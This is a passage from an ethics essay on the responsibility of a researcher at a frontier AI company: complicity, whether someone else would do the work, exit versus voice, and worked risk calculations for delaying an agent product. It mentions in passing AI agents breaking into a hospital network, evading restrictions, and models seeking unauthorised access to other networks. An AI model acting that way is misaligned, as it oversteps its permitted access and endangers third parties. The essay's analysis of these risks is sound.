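However, the work may also make the sale possible. Suppose that the company will certainly launch if S succeeds, with a 2% chance of serious harm. If S does nothing, it launches with probability *p* and a 5% chance of harm. S's work reduces the total risk only if

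*p* × 5% > 2%,

that is, if the company was more than 40% likely to launch without it. Below that, S has made the public less safe by making a dangerous product acceptable to the managers. *Genome Editing in Livestock, Complicity, and the Technological Fix Objection* raises a similar worry about scientists who would edit farm animals to feel less pain. They may want to end factory farming and still help to keep it going, though they are less culpable than scientists who share the industry's aims.

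Capability and safety roles therefore differ morally, but the job title is weak evidence of the difference. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. A safety researcher such as S may also be more to blame than R if S approves a test that S considers inadequate, because managers and regulators rely on S's test results to decide whether the product is safe.

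The payroll clerk does the same work as a clerk at a bakery. The company could not keep its researchers without paying them, so the clerk's contribution is causally necessary, but nothing about the job leads the clerk to think about dangerous agents. If the clerk scores 0.2 for responsibility and 0.1 for contribution, and R scores 0.9 and 0.8, the formula multiplies each pair to give 0.02 and 0.72, so R gets 36 times the blame for the same launch. These scores are invented, but any plausible ones would give a large gap. Lawson adds that a clerk with a family to support and few other job options is almost certainly justified in staying. R could not claim the same justification, since other companies would pay for R's skills.

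### Dividing the harm among 200 people

So many people contribute to decisions in a large organisation that it is hard to say who is responsible for the results. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials, which papers on AI such as *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) still cite. Thompson was dissatisfied with blaming only the person at the top, who may know little about the details, and with blaming the organisation as a whole, which can leave every member feeling excused. He thought people should look at what each official did and knew.

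In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that you should judge a choice by the difference it makes to everyone, not by your share of what a group does together. On this view, if 200 people worked on the product, R would be mistaken to think, "My share is one two-hundredth." Suppose that 100 miners will drown unless four people stand on a platform that raises a lift. Only four people can get there, and you are one of them, but you could instead go elsewhere and save 50 other people by yourself. Your share of the joint rescue would be 25 lives, so comparing shares would lead you to go elsewhere. All the miners would then die, and you would have saved 50 people when you could have helped to save 100.

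The same mistake is easy to make in R's case. Suppose that the serious harm would kill 1,000 people. At a 5% risk, the planned launch would cause an expected 50 deaths, and R's share of these is a quarter of one death. But if R's refusal would delay the launch to month nine, giving the company time for the safeguards, the risk would fall by three percentage points, saving an expected 30 lives. Finishing on time instead of refusing would therefore add 120 times as many expected deaths as R's share.

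If the launch date also depends on another engineer, the same figure of 30 applies to that engineer. The two figures can add up to more than the 30 lives that the delay would save because each measures what would change if one person acted differently. Responsibility doesn't have to sum to a fixed total either. If two people push a car over a cliff with someone inside, each is fully responsible for the murder.

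Dividing can also overstate the difference each person makes. Suppose that the work of any 150 of the 200 would have been enough. Then one person's refusal would change nothing. Bazargan-Forward describes a fund for hiring an assassin. It receives hundreds of small donations, far more than it needs, so one donor's money might never be used. It seems wrong to say that none of the donors is answerable for the murder. Parfit allowed for such cases by holding that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Kutz would say that the donors intentionally took part. Dividing by 200 is appropriate, however, for sharing the cost if the contributors later have to compensate the victims.

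### When one contribution seems to make no difference

Most of the other 199 people are in a weaker position than R, and none of them could delay the launch alone. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), argued that people in such a position should still count the chance that their own act will make the difference. He imagined a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds, so on average buying a chicken leads to one more chicken suffering.

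The argument works for objections too. Suppose that the managers will delay if at least 20 of the 200 object. If R thinks that anywhere from 15 to 24 others will object, with each number equally likely, there is a one in ten chance that R's objection is the twentieth. Objecting then saves an expected three lives. If R has no idea how many others will object, so that every number from 0 to 199 is equally likely, the chance is one in 200. This is the same fraction as before, but here it is a probability, and it applies only because R knows so little. If R has good reason to think that just two others will object, the chance is practically zero, and Kagan's argument gives R almost no reason to join them.

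Kagan also claimed that every case of collective harm ultimately works like this. Parfit had imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom turns up a victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. Kagan replied that the victim feels no pain at the start and agony at the end, so the victim's report must change at some particular turn of the dial, and that turn does the harm. Julia Nefsky rejected this in a reply published the same year, arguing that words like "worse" are vague, just as there is no exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap. A series of steps can therefore lead from comfort to agony although no single step makes the victim worse off. If she is right, there is no tipping point whose probability one could calculate.

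In a later paper, *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky offered another reason to act. A contribution can help bring about an outcome that would have happened without it, as long as the outcome could still fail because too few people contribute. While nobody knows whether enough people will object, one more objection can help.

Kagan's reasoning fits a break-in by an AI agent well, because a break-in is a threshold event. The agent either gets into the hospital's network or stays out, so a slight improvement in its skill has a small chance of deciding the outcome. Nefsky's reasoning better fits a gradual loss of trust in what people read online, which is more like the heap of sand. The dispute matters less for R, because R's contribution is neither small nor redundant.

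### Whether imposing a risk is wrong

R estimates a 95% chance that the product launches and nothing terrible happens. Even if the launch hurts nobody, R could still be complicit in a reckless act, though R would owe no victim an apology or compensation. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done wrong, because of the risk the driver knowingly imposed on other people. If the driver had hit a child, the driver would have had far more to answer for, but the decision to drive would have been no worse.

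The driver comparison has limits, because sober driving also puts strangers at risk, and nobody thinks it is always wrong. Forbidding all risk would forbid ordinary life. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a more workable test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, when you and I drive, we put each other at risk, but we both gain from the roads.

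In the example above, delay saves an expected 30 lives. Suppose the colleague who expects medical benefits is right, and launching six months earlier would save 40 people through faster medical research. If the gains and risks fell evenly on the same public, everyone would have a slightly better chance of survival with the early launch, and R would need a strong reason to insist on waiting. But the gains may go mainly to the company's customers while the risk falls on hospitals that never bought the product, and those hospitals could fairly complain.

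Expected benefits can show that a launch is worthwhile, but even when they reach the people at risk, they don't by themselves entitle the company to decide alone. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because it would improve the patient's chances. The public cannot consent person by person to an AI release. The nearest substitute is a decision by someone who answers to the public and has no financial stake in the result, and R's executives do not fit that description.

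Many ethicists also think it matters whether a person intends a harm or only foresees it. Under the traditional doctrine of double effect, people may sometimes do something they foresee will cause harm if the act is otherwise permissible, the harm is neither their goal nor a means to it, and the good is large enough in proportion to the harm. A break-in does not help the product work, so R and the executives are not like people who harm others on purpose. This makes R less blameworthy than an engineer who wants the weapon to kill.

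R can be to blame without intending harm. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer held that soldiers must not only avoid aiming at civilians but also try to reduce the civilian deaths they foresee, and accept some risk to themselves in doing so. R makes nearly the same demand of the company. If giving up six months of sales would remove more than half the danger, a manager who says the company never meant any harm has not explained why it would not wait.

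### How confident R must be

All of this assumes R's figure of 5%, but the colleague who has seen the same tests says 0.5%. Philosophers have two main views about what to do when someone equally well informed disagrees. Some think R should move a long way towards the colleague's figure. If two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers, neither should assume that the other made the mistake. Others think R may hold firm if R has in fact reasoned better from the evidence, since a colleague's mistaken opinion doesn't cancel good evidence. This second view is hard to apply because R and the colleague each believe they have reasoned better.

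R thinks the delay would lower the risk by 3 percentage points, and the colleague thinks 0.2. At a compromise of 1.6, the midpoint, the delay would be worth having if the harm were more than about 63 times as bad as the delay. The threshold was 33 times on R's estimate and 500 on the colleague's.

If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay, even the colleague should want to wait, so their disagreement about the number doesn't affect the decision. If the harm would be 100 times as bad, waiting is still better at the midpoint of their estimates. But people who compare small probabilities often average them by ratio instead, which gives about 0.8 points and a threshold of roughly 130. By that average, the launch should go ahead. R should not be very sure of being right in that range.

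R can often do better than averaging by finding out which parts of the estimate R and the colleague disagree on. These parts include how often agents misbehave under customers' settings, how often the monitoring misses it and how much damage follows. If they disagree only about the monitoring, they can test it. If the colleague relies on OpenAI's finding that dangerous behaviour fell more than a hundredfold under ordinary settings, R can ask whether letting agents work alone for days counts as an ordinary setting.

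Agreement among R's colleagues is also weaker evidence than it looks. If ten of them all put the risk at 0.5% after talking to one another, their estimates are not independent. People who thought the danger unacceptable may have refused the job or already left, and most of those who remain hold equity. R can't infer from this, however, what any particular colleague's reasons are.

R could also be overestimating the risk. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) described the unilateralist's curse. If many people estimate the same quantity with some error, and any one of them can act alone, the person who acts will tend to be the one with the most extreme estimate. The most frightened of 200 employees has therefore probably overestimated the risk. Likewise, among several companies with similar systems, the most optimistic will tend to launch first.

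The confidence R needs depends on what R plans to do. Asking for a review does little harm if R is wrong, so a worry that R can explain is enough. Refusing to finish the product may harm colleagues and patients, so R should first have asked the best available critic to examine the estimate and still believe that the delay is worthwhile. A manager cannot reasonably require certainty at any stage, since a 5% chance of a crash is reason enough not to board an aircraft.

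### Tobacco and weapons

Critics of frontier developers often compare their staff to people who work for cigarette makers. The comparison fits best where a company knows more about a danger than it admits. In 2006 an American federal judge found that the big cigarette companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades. A researcher who helped with that deception did something worse than make a risky product. If R's managers told customers that the tests had found nothing serious, R would be in a similar position.

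The comparison is poor in other respects. Cigarettes do their damage when people use them as the maker expects, and by the time of that judgment no informed person doubted that they were harmful. The World Health Organization attributes more than seven million deaths a year to tobacco. R's product will probably cause no disaster and might speed up medicine. Most of tobacco's victims are also its customers, whereas the people R worries about may never have heard of the product. That last difference makes R's case worse, because the hospital's patients did not choose the risk.

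Like R, weapons researchers build something powerful for other people to use, often in secret and in fear of a rival. Kutz's Miriam shows that only working in the lab is a weak excuse. But weapons are made to destroy, while an agent that works unsupervised for days has many peaceful uses. A weapon's buyer is also usually a government with some claim to act for its citizens, and defending them can justify building the weapon. R cannot use that justification, because R's company sells to anyone who pays and meets its terms. R's method also carries a danger that weapons work does not, which is that a model may look for a way into someone else's network without being asked to, as OpenAI's models did.

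R's situation is probably closest to that of an aircraft engineer who thinks a promising new aeroplane needs six more months of testing. In both cases the product is useful, the harm would be an accident, the company wants to sell, and some of the people at risk do not use the product. The main difference is that a public regulator must approve the aeroplane before it carries passengers, so the engineer's estimate is not the last independent check.

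## The argument that someone else would do the work

R might accept a share of responsibility for the product and still doubt that refusing would protect anyone, because the company could give the work to another engineer. People have defended many kinds of work in this way, including weapons research and arms sales. In R's case the argument runs as follows:

1. If R refuses, the company will get the work done anyway.
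2. The person who replaces R will be no more careful than R.
3. All that matters morally is the difference R makes to what happens.
4. So R does nothing wrong by finishing the product.

R can look into the claims about the company and the successor by asking around. The claim that only the difference R makes is morally relevant is a claim in moral theory, and many philosophers reject it. The argument also rests on the rarely stated assumption that R has nothing better to do with the time.

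### George the chemist

The best-known test of the argument is a 1973 story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In the version in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor. His wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get George a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the research will go on without George. The philosopher William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) adds the important detail that the next candidate would pursue the research with far greater zeal.

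Williams meant the story as a problem for utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most overall well-being. On that view George should take the job, as Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”* explains. His family would benefit, and the weapons would arrive more slowly than if the keen candidate took the job. Williams thought George still had a strong moral reason to refuse.

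R has less excuse than George, since R could find other work. R also invented the method, so the older chemist's claim that the work will go on regardless is much less certain in R's case.

### How replaceable a frontier researcher is

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in his essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He began with a weaker claim, that one's own act makes only a small difference. In his example, 100 bandits each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit does a hundredth of the total harm, which is one whole lunch. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's lecture notes on the essay, calls this the principle of divisibility.

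The claim that one's act makes no difference at all is harder to answer, because it is sometimes true. Whether it is true of R depends partly on timing. The company could surely replace R within two years, but it plans to launch in three months and needs R's help to do so. If a successor took four months to learn the method, the launch would slip to month seven at the earliest. The delay would help the public only if somebody used the extra time to work on safeguards.

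MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to do good. The organisation spread the idea of replaceability and later partly retreated from it. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that someone who fits a job well is probably not especially replaceable. It recommends asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, and warns that you need much more detailed analysis than most people do before you can confidently claim to be replaceable.

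Pay is another clue to how replaceable a researcher is. An employer has little reason to pay one person far more than the next candidate would accept, unless the next candidate would be worse or would take too long to find. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. The figure therefore suggests that companies regard a few people as nearly irreplaceable, but it is poor evidence about an ordinary researcher.

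MacAskill adds that employers have to pay more for morally controversial work because fewer people want it. If that explains part of R's salary, some able people have already turned down this kind of work, and R is harder to replace than the number of qualified engineers would suggest. But high pay also attracts applicants, so the post would probably not stay empty for long.

AI itself may be making researchers easier to replace. Parmy Olson's column *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said in a television interview that it was strange to do so little programming himself when building frontier models. The column also quotes an Anthropic engineer who, on days when everything worked well, felt that "nothing I do matters". If the company's own models can do most of R's work, losing R will delay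 the launch less.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how quickly frontier developers fill such posts or how the replacements compare with those who left. From this thin evidence, I tentatively conclude that the inventor of a method is hard to replace within three months, while an ordinary member of a large team is fairly easy to replace.

### Whether the successor would be less careful

The usual argument assumes only that the successor would be no better than R. People who work on AI often claim that the successor would be worse. In the online discussion *Do you work at an AI lab?*, one participant urged employees of AI companies to resign. Another, who thought it more likely than not that AI would kill everyone, answered that a successor would probably be almost as good at capability research but care far less about the danger.

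Someone who takes a job that a worried engineer has just left is probably less worried than average. But the successor may inherit R's memorandum, and managers who have just lost an engineer over safety may watch the project more closely. The successor's attitude also matters only to the extent that the job leaves room for care. If the managers set the launch date and the tests, a careful engineer and a careless one will produce much the same product.

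### R's numbers

Suppose that the risk of serious harm is 5% if R does the work and changes nothing about the launch. It is 6% if a less careful successor does the work, and 3% if the post stays empty and the company has to launch a more limited product. (These figures are invented, like R's earlier ones.) If *p* is the chance that the company finds a successor in time, the risk after R leaves is

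*p* × 6% + (1 − *p*) × 3%.

If the chance of replacement is 80%, the chance of harm if R leaves is 5.4%, so the public is slightly safer if R stays. If the chance of replacement is 50%, the chance of harm falls to 4.5%, and the public is safer if R leaves. The two choices are equally risky when the chance of replacement is two thirds. If the harm would kill 1,000 people, staying saves an expected four lives at 80%, and leaving saves an expected five at 50%.

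R probably can't tell whether the chance of being replaced is 50% or 80%, and R's equity gives R a motive to settle on the higher figure. R would do better to ask someone who has hired for such jobs and owns no shares in the company.

The result depends just as much on how careful the successor would be. If the risk under the successor would be 9%, staying is better whenever the chance of replacement is above one third. If the successor would be exactly as careful as R, the 6% becomes 5%, and leaving lowers the risk unless replacement is certain. So the claim that someone else would do the same work shows at most that staying does no harm. R has a reason to stay only if the successor would be worse, or if R could use the position to change the project.

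The calculation also leaves out effects outside R's company. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that a replacement usually leaves another job, which someone else then fills, and so on down a chain. If R's successor comes from a rival's capability team, the rival loses some of what R's company gains. If the successor would otherwise have done safety research, R's departure is worse for the public than the 5.4% suggests. *There are at least four ways of thinking about replaceability* takes the right measure to be the total value of the world if you act minus its total value if you don't. No one can calculate that, but the paper does not treat this as a disaster. It gives only a 20% chance that simpler comparisons lead people badly and avoidably wrong in at least a tenth of career decisions.

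R will also do other work after leaving. Glover noted that a scientist who turns down weapons research can look for useful research instead, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. At an 80% chance of replacement, R's next job has to lower the risk by only 0.4 percentage points to make up for leaving, which a good job in safety research might do.

Glover listed other effects that people forget. A refusal on principle may slightly lower the standing of such work among colleagues, and the person who refuses can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some of this has happened at frontier developers, whose employees were asking former colleagues to consider whether they wanted to keep working on the technology, Fortune reported in September 2026. Glover thought most people who refuse attract little notice, unlike Bertrand Russell. But Coxon's posts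 drew more than 100 million views, according to David Kim in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. A researcher who resigns after several others have will presumably get far fewer.

R might consider compromising by staying and working as slowly as possible without getting fired. Glover considered a weapons scientist who does this and doubted that it would go well. Constant deception is hard to confine to one part of a person's life, and someone who comes to despise their own conduct may stop behaving well in general.

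### Whether only the difference matters

Suppose R has checked all this and still concludes that leaving would raise the risk from 5% to 5.4%. R must then decide whether this increase is the only thing that matters.

Glover was not persuaded by the common reply that we should ask what would happen if everyone reasoned like this, since nobody would build the product if every qualified engineer refused. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that a fair description of R's act has to include its circumstances. If every engineer took such work *when an equally able engineer would otherwise take it*, nothing would change. Leaving out the circumstances can lead to disaster, as when one country disarms because it would be good if every country did.

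The more worrying objection is that the argument would excuse nearly anything. As Glover observed, there is always someone willing to be a hired killer, or to supervise the gas chambers. MacAskill tries to limit the argument by separating "morally controversial" careers, such as engineering for an oil company, from "reprehensible" ones, such as killing for money or trafficking children. He gives some practical reasons against the second group, such as that a decent person would probably be unable to do the job. But he says that the non-consequentialist moral reasons against such careers are typically much stronger. Anyone who draws the line partly for those reasons accepts that the difference one makes isn't all that matters.

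Glover went further, holding that people should accept the argument when the side effects really are too small to count. He also thought it might be better not to publicise this, because most people would abuse it. I doubt many readers would apply the argument to the hired killer, so R needs a separate reason why this work is different. The available one is that the product is useful and the harm would be an unlikely accident.

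MacAskill's best example in favour of the argument is Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler also ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Nearly everyone admires him, so working for a wicked organisation can't always be wrong. MacAskill argues more generally that if a successor would do at least as much harm to the same people, they have no reason to object, and some may benefit.

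R can use only part of this. If the hospital's patients knew the figures, they would prefer R at 5% to the successor at 6%, but they would like it even better if the job stayed empty. R also doesn't resemble Schindler very closely, because R finishes the work on schedule and changes nothing. R could give the equity to charity, which is nearer to what MacAskill had in mind. In reply to MacAskill, a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre cites a man who says he spent more than three decades on Wall Street. When asked how much the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to give away to undo the harm, he said more than they had ever made.

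Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) sets out two connected reasons why Williams rejected the claim about difference. One is that it makes people responsible for too much, including what others do. Williams called this "negative responsibility". In his example, a traveller named Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses and the soldiers fire, a utilitarian holds Jim responsible for the deaths. Many people think killing someone is morally different from failing to stop another person from killing.

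R's work adds two percentage points to the 3% risk that an empty post would leave. For a rough calculation, suppose R gives those two points extra weight, because R helps to cause them, and gives ordinary weight to any risk a successor adds. At an 80% chance of replacement, leaving carries a risk of 5.4%, so it becomes the better choice once R weights the two points more than 1.2 times as heavily as other risk (3 + 2 × 1.2 = 5.4). Even a mild belief that doing harm is worse than allowing it would be enough. If the successor's work would bring the risk to 15%, leaving carries a risk of 12.6%, and R would have to weight the two points almost five times as heavily for leaving to be better. Williams himself thought that Jim should probably shoot, but he objected that utilitarians reached that answer too easily.

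The other reason is integrity, which for Williams meant acting from the commitments that make a person who they are. George has opposed chemical warfare for years. Telling him to drop his opposition because of what another chemist would do treats his deepest convictions as one more item in a calculation. In *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, Nikhil Venkatesh (2024) attributes much of utilitarianism's unpopularity among philosophers to this objection.

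MacAskill answers with the example of Friedrich Engels, who hated his job in a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Marx's research. Engels seems to have acted with great integrity, because the job served what he cared about most. MacAskill adds that many people have no deep commitment against the work in question, and that others have one based on a mistake.

R's commitments differ from George's. R has chosen to build AI agents and wants the product to succeed, but with a later launch and better safeguards. R is committed to not endangering strangers, and if staying really lowers the risk to them, integrity may favour staying. The colleague who wants all such work to stop is much closer to George.

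### The charge of moral self-indulgence

If R leaves and the risk rises to 5.4%, a colleague might say that R has put moral purity ahead of other people's safety. Glover makes this charge against what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle. Solzhenitsyn, the Russian novelist, said in his Nobel Prize speech that a brave person refuses to take part in lies, and that if lies must enter the world, they should not do so through him. Glover compares people who think this way to an old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire by an onion, her one good deed. When other sinners catch hold, she kicks them away because the onion is hers, and it breaks.

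Williams had answered a version of the charge in 1973. He said it would convince only someone who already thought like a utilitarian. Anyone else would take Jim's horror at shooting a captive to express the thought that shooting him would be wrong. Treating the horror as merely an unpleasant feeling to weigh against nineteen lives means treating one's own moral sense as something outside oneself.

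He returned to the subject in a 1976 essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, and drew a distinction more useful to R. A person is self-indulgent when their concern has shifted from other people to their own virtue. Someone who refuses to shoot out of concern for the man in front of them is not self-indulgent, even if refusing leads to a worse result. On this account, people show integrity by acting on what they most deeply care about. Integrity is not itself a motive, and someone who acts in order to have it is thinking about the wrong thing.

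Glover accepted part of the 1973 answer but thought it proved little, because feelings can mislead. An atheist who went to church as a child may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday. The guilt may feel just like a believer's, but he is right to ignore it. Glover also warned against assuming that a decision is right because the person making it is admirable. If Jim says he can't bring himself to do it, he shows a fine trait that has too strong a hold on him. But if he says he has read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must therefore preserve his integrity, the story of the onion applies.

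Glover and Williams disagree less here than they seem to, since both would condemn the Jim who has read the article. R can apply the distinction by asking why R would refuse. If R would be content to leave knowing that a reckless successor was about to start, R's main concern is probably R's own record. If R leaves because of the hospitals, R should want to know how the work will go afterwards and should do what R properly can to make it safer. The charge is serious only where leaving makes things worse. If the chance of replacement is 50%, leaving is safer for the public and also keeps R's hands clean.

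### The same argument made by a company

Frontier developers make a similar argument about themselves. They say that if a careful company stops, careless ones will build the same systems and do it worse, so the careful company has to stay at the frontier. Olson quotes a version that Anthropic published in June 2026. The company said slowing down would be good, but if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe."

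The best defence of this belief has two further parts. Anthropic argued in its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so studying those dangers requires access to such models. A leading company can also influence its rivals and governments in ways that a minor one can't.

Some of the best testimony for that last point comes from a critic, Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead a team that built research infrastructure. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, explains why he left about three months earlier. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable research and working with politicians on regulation. He also says it made real sacrifices, such as delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number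 of capability researchers to safety.

He nevertheless left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed." In his account, the belief that Anthropic is the most responsible developer makes it easy to justify almost anything that keeps the company ahead. Anthropic at first doubted whether it should do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Along the way, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

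Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by helping Chinese developers, who could train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's (a technique called distillation), and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. He is even more concerned that Anthropic's distrust of its competitors and of China has made cooperation harder. A company that justifies its speed by the recklessness of others has a reason to keep believing they are reckless, and he says he did not see how much this had affected his own thinking until he left.

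Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Hamza Faisal, 2026), which cites Business Insider.

Zarkesh doesn't measure the acceleration, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because OpenAI and Google had strong commercial reasons to hurry with or without Anthropic. But he has found a real weakness in the company's version of the argument. A careful company can't treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed when its own conduct is part of the cause. George's refusal doesn't change how keen the other chemist is, whereas companies react to one another. When one of them releases a stronger model, the others speed up, which gives the first a new reason to hurry. Glover called such self-reinforcing effects "spirals" and thought people often underestimated them.

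The reaction can also work in the other direction. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which companies normally guard closely. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch" that could help the companies agree on a common pace, though he allows that OpenAI may favour a pace based on those figures out of self-interest. The case for staying ahead of rivals is weaker if they will slow down when others do, but Anthropic's worry is justified if they would use the pause to overtake. Even that would not answer Olson's question of why an explosive advance in AI should be safer for everyone because it happens at Anthropic first.

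R's managers may use this argument against the six-month delay. Suppose a careless rival has a similar product that carries an 8% risk, and that waiting creates a chance *q* of a launch by the rival that would not otherwise have happened. The delay cuts the company's own risk from 5% to 2%, so it still makes the public safer as long as

2% + *q* × 8% < 5%,

which holds while *q* is below 37.5%. The managers would therefore have to show that the delay is fairly likely to bring about the rival's launch. If they say instead that the rival will launch whatever they do, its 8% is the same either way and gives them no reason to hurry, unless being first would somehow make the rival more careful.

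## Staying in order to influence the project

People who defend staying usually dispute the assumption, used in the calculations about replacement, that R would change nothing about the launch by staying. They argue that an insider can improve the tests, move the date or talk the managers out of a bad plan, and that anyone who resigns gives up that chance.

### Voice and exit

The economist Albert Hirschman described the choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when an organisation they depend on gets worse. Some leave, like a customer who changes brands, which he called exit. Others stay and complain until someone fixes the problem, which he called voice. He was mainly interested in how exit and voice affect each other.

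Hirschman began with the Nigerian railway, which ran badly even though lorries competed with it. He thought competition had reduced the pressure on the railway to improve, contrary to what standard economics predicts. The customers who would have complained loudest about poor service moved their goods to the roads, while public money covered the railway's losses. A frontier developer could decline in the same way. If everybody who worries about safety resigns and investors keep funding the company, the staff who remain for the next launch will be those with the fewest objections.

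Hirschman's case for staying depends partly on being able to leave. Managers listen to complaints partly because the person complaining might leave, even if nobody says so. If R could never leave, the company could safely ignore R. But if R lost nothing by leaving, R would probably go at the first disagreement and never learn to argue well. Hirschman valued loyalty because it keeps people arguing for a while before they go. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa defends this half of the theory against recent writers who think power comes only from being able to leave easily. He argues that limits on exit help bring about collective action.

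Economic theory also gives some support to voice. *Exit vs. Voice*, a working paper about investors and customers, compares selling shares and boycotting a company with staying and engaging with it. In a competitive market, leaving does less than engagement to make the company behave responsibly. An obvious reason is that someone less scrupulous can buy the shares, much as another engineer can take R's job. But the result applies only weakly to R, who can ask for changes but can't vote on them as shareholders can.

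### What an insider can do

R can influence the project most directly by producing evidence. R could run the agents for three days straight, count how often they try to get around a restriction, and include the result in the report to the safety group. Managers will find a failed test harder to dismiss than a worry, because they may have to explain to a regulator why they launched anyway. The test might also show that R was wrong, which would be just as useful.

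Setting a standard has a longer-lasting effect than winning an argument about one product. If R persuades the company to require every agent to pass the three-day test before it runs unattended, the rule will apply even to launches that R never hears about. Rules also spread between companies, and many other developers now have safety frameworks like Anthropic's. But a company can change its own rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

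Persuading managers depends partly on asking for something they can grant. They may refuse a six-month delay but agree to start with fifty customers whose agents the company watches closely. If that cut the risk from 5% to 3.5%, R would achieve half the reduction that the delay would, at a fraction of the cost.

R can also threaten to leave, but the threat has force only if the company would struggle without R. In that case, R could slow the launch by leaving, which makes it harder to argue that staying does little harm. Staying does little harm if R is easy to replace, but then R has little to bargain with. R can bluff only once, because managers who have watched R threaten to resign and then stay will discount every later objection.

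A group has more power, because a company that can replace one engineer in three months can't replace forty. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that outside criticism and objections from staff have achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort. He says that many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies fear staff will conclude "they're the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. Going first is hard because the first person to sign takes most of the risk. R could avoid this by asking a trusted colleague to collect signatures and hand them over only once twenty people have signed.

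Staff can only object to what they know about. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was quietly promoting a draft federal law on AI. The draft would let the federal government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary convinced a single court in Washington that catastrophe was imminent, and the order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin complains that promoting the draft in private made it very hard for insiders to object. Critics attacked it online after the text leaked, and the company then said it would rewrite part of it.

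### The odds R needs

At a 50% chance of replacement, leaving cuts the risk by half a point, whereas an objection that wins the six-month delay cuts it by three. If *s* is the chance that the objection succeeds, staying has the better expected outcome when

*s* × 3 > 0.5,

that is, when R has a better than one in six chance of winning.

Smaller concessions also matter. If R has only a one in ten chance of winning the full delay but a three in ten chance of getting the limited launch, staying lowers the risk by an expected 0.75 points (0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 1.5), which is enough.

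R also doesn't have to decide once and for all. R could object for a month and resign if the managers refuse. Leaving late would help less, because R would have spent the month getting the product nearly ready. Say it cuts the risk by 0.3 points instead of 0.5. This plan beats leaving at once if

*s* × 3 + (1 − *s*) × 0.3 > 0.5,

which requires only about a 7% chance of success. The one-in-six threshold applies to someone who would stay even after losing the argument. A person who is willing to leave can reasonably try at much worse odds.

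This reasoning counts only expected harm. Anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it will want better odds of success, because R keeps building the product in the meantime. R also has a motive to overestimate *s*. The shares vest in month four, and believing that the managers may still change their minds gives R a more respectable reason than money to stay until then.

### What staff have achieved before

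The scientists who built the atomic bomb made the best-known attempt to influence a project from inside. James Franck, a German-born physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, had reportedly joined on the condition that he could give a top government official his views on using the bomb. On 11 June 1945, he and six colleagues completed a report that opposed a surprise attack on Japan. They predicted that it would set off an arms race and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries.

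Franck took the report to Washington, but Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, may never have read it. Ten days earlier, Stimson's advisory committee had recommended using the bomb without warning. Four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, then advised that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

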